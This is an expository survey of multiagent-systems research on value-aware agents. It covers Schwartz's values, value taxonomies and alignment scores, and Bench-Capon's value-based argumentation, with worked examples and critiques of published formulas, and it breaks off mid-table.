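# Agents that reason about human values in multiagent systems research

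## What does it mean for an agent to reason about values?

Value-aware agents are computer programs that use an explicit model of human values, such as fairness or safety, to choose actions, judge rules and explain decisions. Researchers study them in multiagent systems, the branch of artificial intelligence that studies how programs interact with one another and with people. The agents usually operate in a sociotechnical system, which consists of people, organisations and the software that acts for them. An example is a hospital ward where a program advises the doctors. Anyone the system affects is a stakeholder, including patients who never use the program.

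Most software already contains values in a loose sense. Steels (2024), in *Values, Norms and AI*, observes that designers often follow their own moral intuitions and assume that everyone shares them, so values enter a system without anyone writing them down. Researchers who study value-aware agents want to write these values down in a form that a program can compute with and a person can inspect.

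### Agents, norms and rewards

Researchers have never agreed on a definition of "agent". Jennings, Sycara and Wooldridge (1998) acknowledged this in *A Roadmap of Agent Research and Development*, and defined an agent as a computer system, situated in some environment, that is capable of flexible autonomous action to meet its design objectives. They considered a system flexible if it responds to changes in time, takes the initiative towards a goal, and deals with other agents and people when the task requires it. A thermostat is situated and autonomous because it senses a room and acts on it unaided, but they did not count it as an agent because it lacks this flexibility. A calendar program that notices a clash, proposes a new time and negotiates it with the other attendees' programs would qualify as an agent. Those programs and their owners together form a multiagent system, which is several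 agents interacting in a shared environment. If a large language model makes the calendar program's decisions, the program is a language-model agent.

The belief-desire-intention (BDI) architecture is a long-established way to build the part of an agent that makes decisions. The agent's beliefs are what it takes to be true, its desires are the states it should bring about, and its intentions are the plans it has committed to. It picks those plans from a library that a programmer wrote in advance. *Reasoning about Agent Programs using ATL-like Logics* (2012) represents each entry in the library as a rule φ[α]ψ, which means that plan α is a reasonable way to achieve ψ when the agent believes condition φ. For example, walking to a place is reasonable when the distance is short. If the library also holds a plan for driving there, both plans may apply, and the agent needs a way to choose between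 them. Values are a natural basis for that choice, and *No Pizza for You*, by Cranefield, Winikoff and colleagues, presents a BDI agent that selects plans by its user's value priorities.

A norm is a social rule that obliges, permits or forbids something, and that an agent can comply with or violate. *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024) gives examples of a prohibition, "Don't empty the apple orchard", and an obligation, "Pay the cleaner in the next 30 steps". The prohibition applies at all times, and an agent violates the obligation by letting the deadline pass without paying. The norms in force in a multiagent system make up its normative system.

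In the study of learning and planning, a Markov decision process (MDP) describes step-by-step choice with a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a numerical reward for each step. For a robot crossing a room, the states are positions, the actions are moves that sometimes fail because a wheel slips, and the reward might be 10 for reaching the door and −1 for every step on the way. A policy is a rule for what to do in each state, and the robot needs one that earns the most reward on average over time.

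A single number is awkward when several things matter at once. The multi-objective version replaces it with a list:

$$\mathbf{R}: S \times A \times S \to \mathbb{R}^d, \quad d \geq 2$$

Here *S* is the set of states, *A* the set of actions and *d* the number of objectives. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) treats this list of rewards as the crucial difference from an ordinary MDP. *Addressing the issue of stochastic environments and local decision-making* (2022) gives the example of a traveller who wants a trip to be quick, cheap and comfortable. Suppose a taxi scores (−20, −30, 8) for minutes, euros and comfort, and a bus scores (−50, −3, 4). Neither is better on every objective. A traveller who weights the three at 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 gets a total of 1.4 for the taxi and −2.1 for the bus, so the taxi is the better choice. With weights of 0.1,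 0.8 and 0.1, the totals are −25.2 and −7.0, and the bus is better. If safety and fairness replaced minutes and euros, the weights would roughly describe a person's values.

### Values in psychology and in programs

Much of this research borrows its idea of a value from the social psychologist Shalom Schwartz. His *Basic Human Values* defines values as desirable goals that hold across situations, vary in importance and serve as guiding principles in people's lives. Values are beliefs tied to emotion, and they motivate people. People rank their values and use them as standards for judging actions, policies and one another. Values differ from norms because they are abstract and ranked, while a norm usually concerns a specific action or situation.

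Schwartz's theory has ten basic values: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. Schwartz concedes that no test can prove such a list complete, but when researchers in 18 countries added survey items for local values they thought might be missing, the analysis revealed no additional basic value. The ten values form a circle. Neighbouring values are compatible, so pursuing achievement tends to help in pursuing power. Values far apart tend to conflict. Achievement conflicts with benevolence, for example, because a person absorbed in their own success has less time for people who need help. Samples from 67 nations support this structure.

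People differ in how they rank values, and their rankings correlate with their attitudes on concrete questions. Among more than 35,000 respondents to the European Social Survey, those who put more weight on universalism tended to agree more that gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish, while those who put more weight on conformity and tradition tended to agree less. Multiagent researchers call the relative importance that a person or group gives to each value a value system, and write it either as numerical weights or as an order relation (*Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences*, 2025). Rankings can also change. Schwartz reports that people generally give more importance to values their circumstances let them pursue and less to those they cannot pursue, except that power and security matter more to people who lack them. If a program records a user's value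 system only once, that record may therefore go out of date.

Agent researchers have used less of Schwartz's account of values than they could have. *On Conforming and Conflicting Values* (2019) criticizes most earlier work for treating values as abstract entities with a preference order and using them as a means to another end, leaving aside the pattern of conflicts that makes Schwartz's account interesting. Researchers also do not always use Schwartz's list of ten values. Atkinson and Bench-Capon, in *Value-based Argumentation*, find that a very general list often fits a particular problem badly, and that researchers still commonly draw up a set of values for the problem at hand.

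Schwartz's values hold across situations, but a program acts in one situation at a time and needs something it can calculate there. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore adopts a working definition of values as abstract concepts that guide behaviour and whose interpretation depends on context. A value's grounding is the concrete, computable meaning its label is given in one domain. For gender equality, the grounding might be the gap between men's and women's pay. An action, rule or outcome then promotes the value if it narrows the gap and demotes the value if it widens it. The choice of grounding is contentious, since economists have several rival formulas for income inequality alone.

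Someone also has to find out which values are at stake, how each person ranks them, and what ranking could represent the group. Researchers call these tasks, collectively, value inference.

### Acceptable, aligned and aware

If a program removes posts from a social media platform for a year and nobody complains, its behaviour is acceptable. We can conclude little else, because nobody has stated the standard for judging it, and the lack of complaints may be luck.

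Now suppose the owners name a value, the protection of children, and decide to measure it, for example, by the share of pornographic posts that reach minors' accounts. If that share stays close to zero, the program's behaviour is aligned with the value, even if the program is a plain filter with no representation of children.

A value-aware program has a representation of human values and uses it. In an example from Steels, a user asks why a platform has blocked them, and the system cites the community rule they broke and the value it reflects.

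An agent can be aware of a norm or value without being aligned with it, and the reverse is also possible. A driver who knows that a red light means stop may still go through it when in a hurry on an empty road. Steels calls such a driver norm-aware but not norm-aligned. A text generator trained on human writing, by contrast, picks up the values in its data without any explicit statement of them, and its output may or may not match what users want.

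Calling behaviour "aligned" in this sense assumes that someone can check whether it is. In *On Autonomy, Governance, and Values*, Noriega and Plaza explicitly assume that the state of the world is observable and that one can tell from it how far a value is satisfied. They apply this assumption to urban water use, where lower consumption per person stands for sustainability. The assumption seems much safer there than it would be for dignity, which is harder to measure with any set of indicators.

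Researchers outside this community use the term "value alignment" more loosely. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2025), a systematic review of 172 papers, found that definitions of the term were diverse, often shallow and sometimes missing. The reviewers thought one definition, by Serramia and colleagues, was far removed from the rest because it concerns preferences over norms. That usage is ordinary in multiagent research, where value alignment can describe the effect of a norm as well as the behaviour of an agent.

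Value awareness has a more definite meaning, which it owes largely to Nardine Osman of the Artificial Intelligence Research Institute in Barcelona (IIIA-CSIC). Osman (2025), in *Value-Aware Multiagent Systems*, sets it out like a dictionary entry. A value-aware AI system identifies and understands a human's value system, abides by it, and explains its own behaviour and that of others in terms of it. Each part of the definition is also an item on a research agenda:

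- **Identify and understand.** Researchers have to represent values with a formal meaning, learn what they mean to the people concerned, and either combine individual value systems into a collective one or give the group a way to agree on one, such as negotiation.
- **Abide.** Agents need ways of deciding that respect the value system, and multiagent systems need norms that promote it.
- **Explain.** Systems need to state which values an action served or harmed, whether a program or a person took it.

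Osman's group has been working on this agenda with Hospital del Mar in Barcelona. The researchers assemble patient cases, each with the patient's condition, an action and the change that followed, and ask doctors whether the action promoted, demoted or did not affect each of four principles of medical ethics: beneficence, non-maleficence, autonomy and justice. An algorithm then searches for the formulas that best fit the doctors' answers. The planned system would use these formulas to show medical staff how well a possible action accords with each principle, and a multi-objective MDP would help to assess whole treatment protocols. The doctors' study was still under way when Osman described the project, so it illustrates the plan but does not yet show that it works. Osman also calls explanation in terms of values "underdeveloped", so that third of the definition is still mostly an aim.

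Osman's definition differs from Steels's usage in requiring a value-aware system to abide by the values it has identified, a test the driver at the red light would fail. For Steels, awareness means representing values explicitly, and compliance is separate. *Value Engineering in AI*, the call for papers for the VALE 2026 workshop, takes a position in between, that systems that understand and reason about values would make value-aligned decisions as a result. The driver is a fair objection to the claim that such decisions follow from understanding and reasoning. Osman's definition is safer to work with because it requires alignment to be demonstrated separately.

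More generally, Steels worries that representing values formally could make them less flexible and add to technocratic control. Parliaments leave laws partly ambiguous on purpose, so that courts can adapt them as society changes. Until researchers know how to preserve flexibility, privacy and self-determination, Steels advises against hurrying value-aware AI into practical use.

### Where the work came from

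The oldest source is research on AI and law. In 1993 Donald Berman and Carole Hafner argued that when precedents do not settle a case, programs that reason from precedent should consider the purposes behind the rules, as lawyers do. In some well-known disputes over wild animals, for instance, protecting property owners conflicts with protecting free enterprise. Atkinson and Wyner (2013), in *The Value of Values*, trace how Trevor Bench-Capon at the University of Liverpool combined this idea with the philosopher Chaïm Perelman's view that whether an argument succeeds depends on its audience. The result was value-based argumentation, which Bench-Capon presents in *Persuasion in Practical Argument Using Value-based Argumentation Frameworks* as a model of disagreements in which neither side is demonstrably wrong. Later work on values in agents kept the premise that a difference in how two people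 rank values is not a mistake for a program to correct.

A second source was research on norms, which covers how obligations, permissions and prohibitions can coordinate programs that make their own decisions. Researchers in this area used values to judge which norms a system ought to have. They developed this work around agents they designed themselves. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) objects that the field's definition of a norm assumes a designed cognitive mechanism and so does not apply to language models, whose workings the researcher may not know.

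Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, gave the problem its name and much of its urgency. In *Of myths and moonshine*, Russell (2014) urged the field of AI to change its goal from pure intelligence to intelligence "provably aligned with human values". Another of his essays, published by Edge, describes a household robot that watches its owner make coffee in the morning and learns from this what the owner wants, without coming to want coffee itself. Value-awareness researchers often cite Russell's goal, but they have relaxed it. Noriega and Plaza say that "provably" need not mean a formal proof, and ask only for an objective way to determine how far a system is aligned. This is a much weaker requirement, and most results in value-awareness research make sense only if one accepts it.

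### Venues and research groups

The main outlet is the International Conference on Autonomous Agents and Multiagent Systems (AAMAS), formed by the merger of three earlier meetings and first held in Bologna in 2002. According to *Welcome Message from the Chairs* (2026) from IFAAMAS, the foundation that runs the conference, the 2026 main track accepted 338 of 1,359 reviewed submissions as full papers. The subject area closest to values, on coordination, organisations, institutions, norms and ethics, received 53 submissions, compared with 385 for learning and 191 for a new area on generative and agentic AI. Values are therefore a small part of what AAMAS covers, although papers on them also appear in other subject areas. The community's journal, *Autonomous Agents and Multi-Agent Systems*, began in 1998, and its authors can present recent articles at the conference.

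Much of the discussion takes place at two workshop series. COINE, whose initials stand for the same five topics as the AAMAS area, began in 2006 with a meeting on norms and added the E for ethics in 2020. It usually meets alongside AAMAS, and Osman gave the talk on value awareness there in 2024. The workshop on Value Engineering in AI (VALE) is newer and more specialised. It has met every year since 2023, in Kraków, Santiago de Compostela, Bologna and, in August 2026, Bremen. It is also small. *Value Engineering in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the proceedings of the Bologna meeting, contains 15 papers chosen from 19 submissions. VALE is much less selective than AAMAS, which accepts about one in four of the full papers submitted.

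IIIA-CSIC in Barcelona is the most prominent centre. Osman, Noriega and Plaza work there, as does Carles Sierra, who has worked on choosing norms by their effect on values. The institute is a partner in VALAWAI, an EU-funded project on value-aware AI, along with the medical research institute IMIM in Barcelona, Sony's computer science laboratory in Paris, and Steels at Studio Stelluti in Brussels. *Awareness in robotics* (2024) describes the project's main product as a toolbox of components for representing values and norms and linking them to decisions. Liverpool is still the main centre for value-based argumentation. Work on values in BDI agents began as a collaboration between Otago in New Zealand and the Dutch universities of Delft and Utrecht.

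## How can a value be written so that a program can use it?

A program cannot calculate anything from the word "fairness" alone. It needs at least a record of which options serve fairness, and preferably a way to measure how fair a situation is and how much fairness matters compared with other values. Researchers have used five main representations: labels, rankings, numerical weights, functions that score states of the world, and goals that depend on context. Richer representations let an agent work out more, but someone has to supply more information, which creates more opportunities for error.

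### From labels to goals

An example shows the differences. People use uHelp, an app from IIIA-CSIC, to find help within their social network, such as someone to lend chairs for a party. Suppose an agent in an app like this has to choose which member to ask to drive a neighbour to hospital. Ana lives next door but has already done four jobs this week, while Ben lives twenty minutes away and has done none.

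With labels, a programmer tags "ask Ben" as promoting fairness and "ask Ana" as promoting convenience, and the agent looks up the tags. This is quick to do and easy to inspect, but the tags stay the same when circumstances change. If Ben has done six jobs by Friday, asking Ben still counts as fair. The agent also has no tag for an option that the programmer did not foresee. *Value Engineering for Autonomous Agents* (Montes, Osman and colleagues, 2023) criticises earlier research on moral machines for using values as labels that play no real part in an agent's reasoning. This practice is common. *A Review of AI Agent Reasoning with Values* (Morgan and Wyner) examined 57 articles and found that they often leave "value" undefined, as a placeholder for preferences that someone else will fill in.

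A ranking adds an order of importance. If fairness comes before convenience, the agent asks Ben. People can often supply a ranking without much trouble. *Modelling Human Values for AI Reasoning* (Osman and d'Inverno, 2024) reports that three doctors at Hospital del Mar agreed on justice first, then non-maleficence, autonomy and beneficence. But a ranking doesn't specify how much more important one value is than another, so the agent would still ask Ben even if he lived two hours away.

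Numerical weights let the agent trade one value against another, as in the choice between the taxi and the bus. In Schwartz's questionnaire, for example, people rate each value from −1 (opposed to their values) through 0 (not important) to 7 (of supreme importance). Osman and d'Inverno note that a program can easily turn a ranking into numbers, but the numbers then contain information that nobody gave. The weights 4, 3, 2 and 1 fit the doctors' ranking as well as 100, 3, 2 and 1 do, but the two sets would lead to different decisions. Weights also don't specify how fair any particular option is.

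A function that scores states of the world provides that measurement. It could take the number of jobs each member has done and return a fairness score. The agent would compare the state after asking Ana with the state after asking Ben, and its answer would change over the week. Carles Sierra and colleagues took this approach in 2021, treating values as preferences over states of the world and judging a set of norms by how far it moves a system towards the preferred states (Osman and d'Inverno, *Human Values in Multi-Agent Systems*, 2023). The method depends on predicting those states, and a person has to write the function by hand. If the function returns only a total, the total doesn't show which idea of fairness the function uses.

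Montes and colleagues proposed writing values as goals that depend on context. The goal for gender equality, for example, could be equal pay and career advancement for equal work in the workplace, and an even division of domestic tasks at home. The goals are fuzzy, which means that an agent can satisfy them to a degree. Each goal has a threshold that reflects the importance of the value, and the agent acts when satisfaction falls below the threshold. For economic equality, they suggest the Gini index, a standard measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same amount. If we take satisfaction to be one minus the index, a society with an index of 0.3 satisfies the goal to degree 0.7. An agent with a threshold of 0.8 would then try to reduce inequality, but an agent with a threshold of 0.5 would not.

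Explicit goals also help with planning. Morgan and Wyner point out that an agent with a goal can accept a worse step now for a better result later, while an agent with only values may take whichever step best suits those values at each moment. But thresholds are a poor guide to trade-offs, because if two goals are both below their thresholds and the agent can improve only one, they don't determine which one it should choose. The paper by Montes and colleagues is a proposal without an experiment, and it leaves open where the goals should come from.

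### The value taxonomy

Osman and d'Inverno (2024), in *A Computational Framework for Human Values*, put most of these ingredients into one structure. Their value taxonomy begins with a general word and divides it into narrower ideas, until it reaches conditions that a program can check. Formally, it is

$$\mathcal{V} = (N, E, I), \qquad N = N_l \cup N_\phi$$

where *N* is a set of nodes, *E* is a set of arrows between them, and *I* is a function that gives nodes their importance or leaves it undefined. The set $N_l$ contains label nodes, such as "fairness" or "reciprocity". The set $N_\phi$ contains property nodes, which are statements that a program can verify in a given state of the world, such as "this member has offered help more often than they have asked for it". An arrow from one node to another means that the first is the more general concept.

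The nodes and arrows form a directed acyclic graph, so following the arrows never leads back to the starting node. A node can have more than one parent, unlike in a simpler tree structure. Equal treatment, for example, has two parents because it is a narrower form of both social justice and equality. Property nodes can appear only at the bottom. If they appeared higher up, a program would have to check whether one property logically includes another, which Osman and d'Inverno left for future work. A label can also have no property beneath it, but then the program cannot yet evaluate that part of the value.

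The taxonomy's arrows are easy to misuse. In the longer *Modelling Human Values for AI Reasoning*, Osman and d'Inverno borrow the psychologist Meg Rohan's example of a person who prizes power and wants a new car to maintain their social superiority. They treat owning the car as a property node under power, but the car is a means to power, not a narrower kind of power. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) instead links values as means and ends, so asking a person why they value something leads to the next value. It argues that an agent that knows some of a person's values could then infer others, including the person's attitude to a large-scale catastrophe they had never been asked about. A taxonomy doesn't support such inferences, because knowing that someone cares about reciprocity doesn't reveal why they want it.

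### Why importance has to be an average

Osman and d'Inverno rate importance on a scale from −1 (opposition to a value) to 1 (utmost importance). They require the numbers in a taxonomy to be coherent, meaning that a parent's importance must be an aggregate of its children's. For example, fairness cannot matter a lot if every narrower idea under it matters little.

They want the aggregation function **A** to have three properties. The order of the children should make no difference (symmetry). If all the children have the same importance, the parent should have it too (idempotence). Raising a child's importance should never lower the parent's (monotonicity). Now let *λ* be the list of the children's numbers, with *m* the smallest and *M* the largest. Replacing every number with *m* cannot raise the result, and replacing every number with *M* cannot lower it, so

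$$m = \mathbf{A}(m,\dots,m) \;\leq\; \mathbf{A}(\lambda) \;\leq\; \mathbf{A}(M,\dots,M) = M$$

The parent's importance therefore lies between that of its least and most important children, and a symmetric, monotonic function that behaves like this is an averaging operator. If two children are each at 0.5, adding them would put the parent at 1 and multiplying them would put it at 0.25, so neither operation is an averaging operator. The ordinary mean, the median, the minimum and the maximum all qualify. Osman and d'Inverno choose the mean, and Schwartz also averages when combining single values into broader types.

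Taking the mean can lower a value's importance when a minor aspect of it is added. Suppose fairness has a single child with importance 0.9, so fairness also has importance 0.9. If an engineer adds a second aspect of fairness with importance 0.1, the importance of fairness drops to 0.5, although nobody cares less about it. Taking the maximum would avoid this.

Coherence also lets a program fill in missing numbers, which is useful because few people will rate every node. If fairness has importance 0.6 and one of its two children has 0.8, the other must have 0.4. Osman and d'Inverno give an algorithm that repeats this reasoning up and down the graph and stops with an error if the numbers people supplied contradict each other. The printed version does not check that its results stay within range, so a parent at 0.9 with one child at 0.5 would give the other child 1.3, which is above the allowed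 maximum.

### Fairness in two communities

The fairness taxonomy for uHelp came from meetings with potential users. An association of single parents in Barcelona understood fairness as balanced give and take, because its members did not want people who constantly asked for help and never offered any. A second community, in which volunteers support older people, found that idea unsuitable because older members should feel free to ask for help without volunteering in return. It understood fairness as a balanced division of labour among the volunteers.

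The taxonomy includes both ideas. Fairness divides into reciprocity and fair treatment. Reciprocity leads to balanced give and take, which has two property nodes. Property *p*₁ compares a member's requests with their offers of help, while *p*₂ compares requests with the times the member actually helped. The difference matters to people who volunteer but are never chosen. Fair treatment leads to balanced division of labour, whose property *p*₃ requires the distribution of tasks among volunteers to differ from an equal one by less than a threshold *ε*. Fair treatment also leads to fitting reward, the idea that harder tasks deserve more. Osman and d'Inverno added that label for illustration, and it has no property yet.

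A community gets its own version of the taxonomy, $\mathcal{V}_c = (N, E, I_c)$, which keeps the nodes and arrows and changes only the importance. The volunteers for older people assign importance 0 to *p*₁ and *p*₂ and 0.9 to *p*₃. The single parents see the new branch, decide they like it too, and choose 0.8 for *p*₁, 0 for *p*₂ and 0.7 for *p*₃. If a community needs an idea that the general taxonomy lacks, someone first adds it to the general taxonomy, which therefore comes to include every meaning that any community has used. The program can hide branches with zero importance when it displays the result.

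Alignment is then a calculation over the property nodes. For an entity *e*, which can be a person, a program or a whole community, the general formula is

$$\mathcal{A}(e,\mathcal{V}_c)=\bigoplus_{p\in N_{\phi,c}} f\big(sd(p,e),\, I_c(p)\big)$$

Here *sd* is the degree to which *e*'s behaviour satisfies property *p*, *f* adjusts that degree for the property's importance, and ⊕ combines the results. Osman and d'Inverno do not specify *f* or ⊕. In their example, they multiply each degree by the property's importance, add up the products and divide by the number of property nodes.

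Suppose a mutual-aid community has norms that spread tasks evenly, so that *p*₃ has satisfaction 0.9, and incentives to volunteer that work only moderately, so that *p*₁ has 0.5. For this calculation Osman and d'Inverno set the importance of *p*₁ to 1 and of *p*₃ to 0.5. The result is

$$\mathcal{A} = \frac{1 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.9}{2} = 0.475$$

This score is easy to misread. A community that satisfied both properties completely would score only 0.75, because the formula divides by the number of properties instead of the sum of their weights. Dividing by the sum would raise this score to 0.63. The 2 in the denominator also leaves out *p*₂, which has zero importance but is still a node under the definition. Counting it would lower the score to 0.32. The scores can be used to rank different behaviours under one taxonomy, but they aren't comparable between communities with different taxonomies.

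The labels have no direct effect on the score either. Osman and d'Inverno acknowledge that a machine may need only the property nodes to align its behaviour, and they justify the rest of the structure as a way for people to discuss and revise what a value should mean. This division seems right to me, but it makes alignment depend heavily on the properties.

### A property that rewards the wrong behaviour

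The text of the paper describes give and take plainly: a member should not ask for more help than they volunteer. The printed property is

$$p_1 \;\overset{def}{=}\; \frac{\#requests}{\#offers} > 1$$

which holds when a member asks for help *more* often than they offer it. The formula for the degree of satisfaction points the same way. With *R* as the ratio of requests to offers,

$$sd(e,p_1)=\begin{cases}\dfrac{R-1}{\max R-1} & \text{if } R>1\\[2ex] R-1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

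The designer chooses max *R*, the largest ratio to allow for. If it is 5, three members would score as follows.

| Requests | Offers | *R* | Satisfaction of *p*₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 0.2 | −0.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 2 | 5 | 1 |

Under the printed formula, the member who takes the most and gives the least is rated the fairest. An agent that maximised *p*₁ would prompt people to request favours they did not need and discourage them from offering any. If it succeeded, the app would fill with requests that nobody answered. Osman and d'Inverno also imagine the system preventing members who fail the give-and-take property from asking for help, and under this formula those would be the generous members. The worked example changes meaning too. With max *R* at 5, a satisfaction of 0.5 describes a community that makes three requests for every offer, and better incentives to volunteer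 would lower its score.

The error appears in the first version of the paper, *A computational framework of human values for ethical AI*, which Osman and d'Inverno released in May 2023. The longer *Modelling Human Values for AI Reasoning* repeats the property and the satisfaction formula, and adds a sentence confirming that satisfaction rises with the ratio. *A computational framework for human values*, the February 2026 revision of their 2023 preprint, still contains both formulas. The intended meaning is clear because the definition of a taxonomy in the conference paper correctly has offers exceeding requests, and *Human Values in Multi-Agent Systems* allows a member's requests to reach at most 125% of the help they have given.

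The mistake did not affect any results, because Osman and d'Inverno assumed the satisfaction figures of 0.5 and 0.9 rather than calculating them. That may also be why it went unnoticed, since nobody had to check what the formula gave for a real member. An advantage of an explicit formula is that an outsider can find such an error by reading it.

Inverting the fraction only partly fixes it. Satisfaction would then keep rising with the ratio of offers to requests, so the ideal member would offer constantly and hardly ever ask, which fits poorly with an app meant to help single parents. Reversing *p*₂ would also cause a problem. If one volunteer answers each request, total requests equal total jobs done, so the members cannot all have done more jobs than they requested. The 125% limit avoids both problems, but taken literally, it stops newcomers from asking for anything until they have helped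 someone. Wider alignment research studies such gaps between the written and intended objectives as reward misspecification.

### Does scoring outcomes assume consequentialism?

Judging behaviour by checking properties of the resulting state seems to assume consequentialism, the view that only the results of an action make it right or wrong. Someone who thinks lying is wrong even when it turns out well could object that choosing this method settles a moral dispute before any stakeholder has given an opinion.

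Osman and d'Inverno reply that a property can concern the action itself, such as whether it is permitted, if the formal language is expressive enough. Montes and colleagues add that Schwartz's theory is neutral between actions and outcomes, since people use values to judge both, as well as plans. But they accept a consequentialist view of norms, writing that a norm "is not moral in itself" and is moral only to the extent that its effects agree with the members' values.

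The reply holds for what a taxonomy can represent, but the simple averaging formula undermines it. In an example with three properties of importance 1, one is that the agent has not lied. An honest action satisfies that property fully and the other two to degree 0.2, so it scores 0.47. A lie scores 0 on honesty and 0.9 on each of the others, which averages to 0.6. The agent therefore lies, because the other two properties outweigh honesty. A designer could keep the prohibition on lying absolute by discarding forbidden actions before scoring the rest. The general formula also allows a stricter way of combining properties, because the argument for averaging applies only to importance. A designer who copies the worked example will get the consequentialist version by default.

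### Which formula is fairness?

The other objection is that a single word can cover formulas that cannot all hold. Klingefjord (2024), in the talk *What are Human Values, and How Do We Align AI to Them?*, observes that one person's conception of freedom may differ entirely from another's, and that the word does not specify how or when it applies. The two uHelp communities define fairness in conflicting ways. Suppose ten older people only ask for help, and five volunteers share the jobs equally. This is perfectly fair if fairness means division of labour, but if it means give and take, as it did for the single parents, all ten older people are behaving unfairly. Both standards can be met only if the older people start volunteering, which their community did not want to require.

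Osman and d'Inverno hold that there is no universal taxonomy for fairness, only the taxonomies of particular people and groups, and that an agent can keep a separate taxonomy for what it believes someone else values. This works well when the communities are separate, but less well when people with different ideas of fairness share one system, because they still need a common formula or a way to agree on one. It also departs from Schwartz, for whom values hold across situations. If fairness means one thing to single parents and another to volunteers who help older people, the two meanings share only a parent node labelled "fairness" in the taxonomy.

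People who agree on an idea may still disagree on the formula for it. Property *p*₃ counts tasks, so it treats five drives to hospital as equal to five changed light bulbs. The result also depends on the threshold *ε*. If the distribution of tasks differs from an equal one by 0.1, the volunteers satisfy *p*₃ to degree 0.5 when *ε* is 0.2, but violate it when *ε* is 0.05. Collecting more value words does not help to choose a formula. *Values in the Wild* (2025) identified 3,307 distinct values in real conversations with Anthropic's Claude and arranged them in four levels, with equivalents for all of Schwartz's values, but the hierarchy consists of labels and has no properties for a program to check.

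In the uHelp work, stakeholders discuss the labels and engineers write the properties. Osman and d'Inverno expect ordinary users to approve or reject parts of a taxonomy, but not to examine the details. The reversed *p*₁ shows the risk, since a single parent could approve "balanced give and take" without ever seeing the inequality that defines it. It would be safer to show parents the member who asked for help ten times and offered it twice, and ask whether that is fair.

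## How does an agent weigh values when it chooses an action?

An agent that can measure fairness and convenience still needs a way to choose when no option serves both. Researchers have developed three main methods. Some agents set out arguments for and against each action and disregard objections based on less important values. Others predict how each plan would affect every value and choose the plan with the best total score. A third group tests each action against moral rules and ethical principles, and can use the same test to judge other agents' actions.

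### Arguments and audiences

Value-based argumentation extends a model of debate that Phan Minh Dung published in 1995. Dung's model represents only which arguments attack which, not what they are about. A defensible position is a set of arguments that do not attack one another and together counter every attack from outside. If no further arguments can join the set, it is a preferred extension.

In Dung's model, an attack always succeeds if the attacking argument itself stands. Bench-Capon thought this suited questions of fact but not a dispute over taxes, where one side wants to raise them for the sake of equality and the other wants to cut them for the sake of enterprise. Both sides may agree about what the taxes would do, and both may regard equality and enterprise as good. They differ over which is more important. Bench-Capon therefore added values and audiences to the model:

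$$\langle AR,\ attacks,\ V,\ val,\ P\rangle$$

*AR* is the set of arguments, *attacks* lists which argument attacks which, *V* is the set of values, and *val* gives each argument the one value it promotes. *P* is the set of audiences. An audience is simply a ranking of the values, so two people with the same ranking are the same audience. An attack that succeeds for audience *a* is a defeat:

$$defeats_a(A,B) \iff attacks(A,B)\ \text{ and not }\ val(B) \succ_a val(A)$$

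An attack on an argument fails only if the audience ranks that argument's value above the attacking argument's value, so it succeeds if the two arguments share a value or the audience has no preference. Atkinson and Bench-Capon give the example of Sarah, who cannot go on holiday if she buys a new car. Buying the car is an argument against the holiday, but if she prefers the holiday, she can ignore that argument and keep driving her old car.

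To find out which arguments an audience should accept, a program first deletes every attack that fails. It then accepts every argument that has no remaining attacker, removes the arguments that the accepted ones defeat, and repeats these two steps until no arguments are left. This produces exactly one set of accepted arguments, unless some arguments with the same value attack each other in a circle.

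### Hal and Carla

Bench-Capon's main example comes from the legal theorists Coleman and Christie. Hal, a diabetic, loses his insulin through no fault of his own. Before he falls into a coma, he runs to the house of Carla, who is also diabetic. She is not home, and he uses some of her insulin. The questions are whether Hal was justified and whether he owes Carla compensation. The example begins with four arguments.

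| | Argument | Value | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Hal may use someone else's property to save his life | life | |
| B | It is wrong to infringe Carla's property rights | property | A |
| C | If Hal pays Carla, he has not infringed her rights | property | B |
| D | Nobody should die because they are poor, so Hal need not pay | life | C |

Suppose the audience ranks life above property. Nothing attacks D, so the audience accepts it. D defeats C because life outranks property. B then has no undefeated attacker, so the audience accepts B too. B attacks A, but the attack fails because property ranks below life. The audience therefore accepts A, B and D, which means that Hal infringed Carla's rights, was justified in doing so, and owes her nothing.

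If the audience ranks property above life, it still accepts D, but D's attack on C now fails. C defeats B, which leaves A unchallenged. The audience accepts A, C and D, so Hal may take the insulin but has to pay for it.

Both audiences accept A, which makes it "objectively acceptable" in Bench-Capon's terms. B and C are "subjectively acceptable" because their acceptance depends on the ranking. People who rank life and property differently can therefore still agree that Hal may take the insulin. In Dung's original model, by contrast, D would defeat C, B would survive and defeat A, and Hal would have to leave the insulin.

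The agreement ends if someone objects that Hal is endangering Carla's life. This objection promotes life and attacks A. Hal's defenders can reply with C, since Carla can replace the insulin if he pays her. But an audience that ranks life first has already rejected C, so the objection defeats A. An audience that ranks property first accepts C, and A survives. Oddly, only an audience that ranks property above life now lets Hal save himself. This is because C is labelled only with property, although it now protects Carla's life as well. *Preference-based argumentation*, a generalisation of Bench-Capon's theory, allows an argument to promote several values.

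Bench-Capon deals with the objection by adding a fact. If Hal checked that Carla had plenty of insulin, she was never in danger. Facts count as a value that every audience must rank highest, because otherwise people could reject a fact by preferring something else. If the fact is disputed, a determined opponent can believe whichever version suits them, and persuasion may fail.

The calculation is quick when the ranking of values is known. Finding out whether an argument is acceptable to everyone is harder, because the number of possible rankings grows very fast with the number of values. Two values can be ranked in two ways, but Schwartz's ten can be ranked in 3,628,800, and in the worst case a program may have to check them all. Bench-Capon expected most disputes to involve only a few values.

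### Generating the arguments

A person wrote the arguments about Hal, but an agent that acts on its own needs a way to produce such arguments itself. *Action-Based Alternating Transition Systems for Arguments about Action* (Atkinson and Bench-Capon, 2007) provides a template: in circumstances R, the agent should do A, because A leads to circumstances S, in which goal G holds, and G promotes value V. The template separates the goal from the value so that a critic can accept that an action would achieve its goal and still ask why the goal is worth achieving.

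An argument of this form holds only provisionally. Seventeen critical questions can challenge it, and they fall into three stages.

| Stage | Questions |
|---|---|
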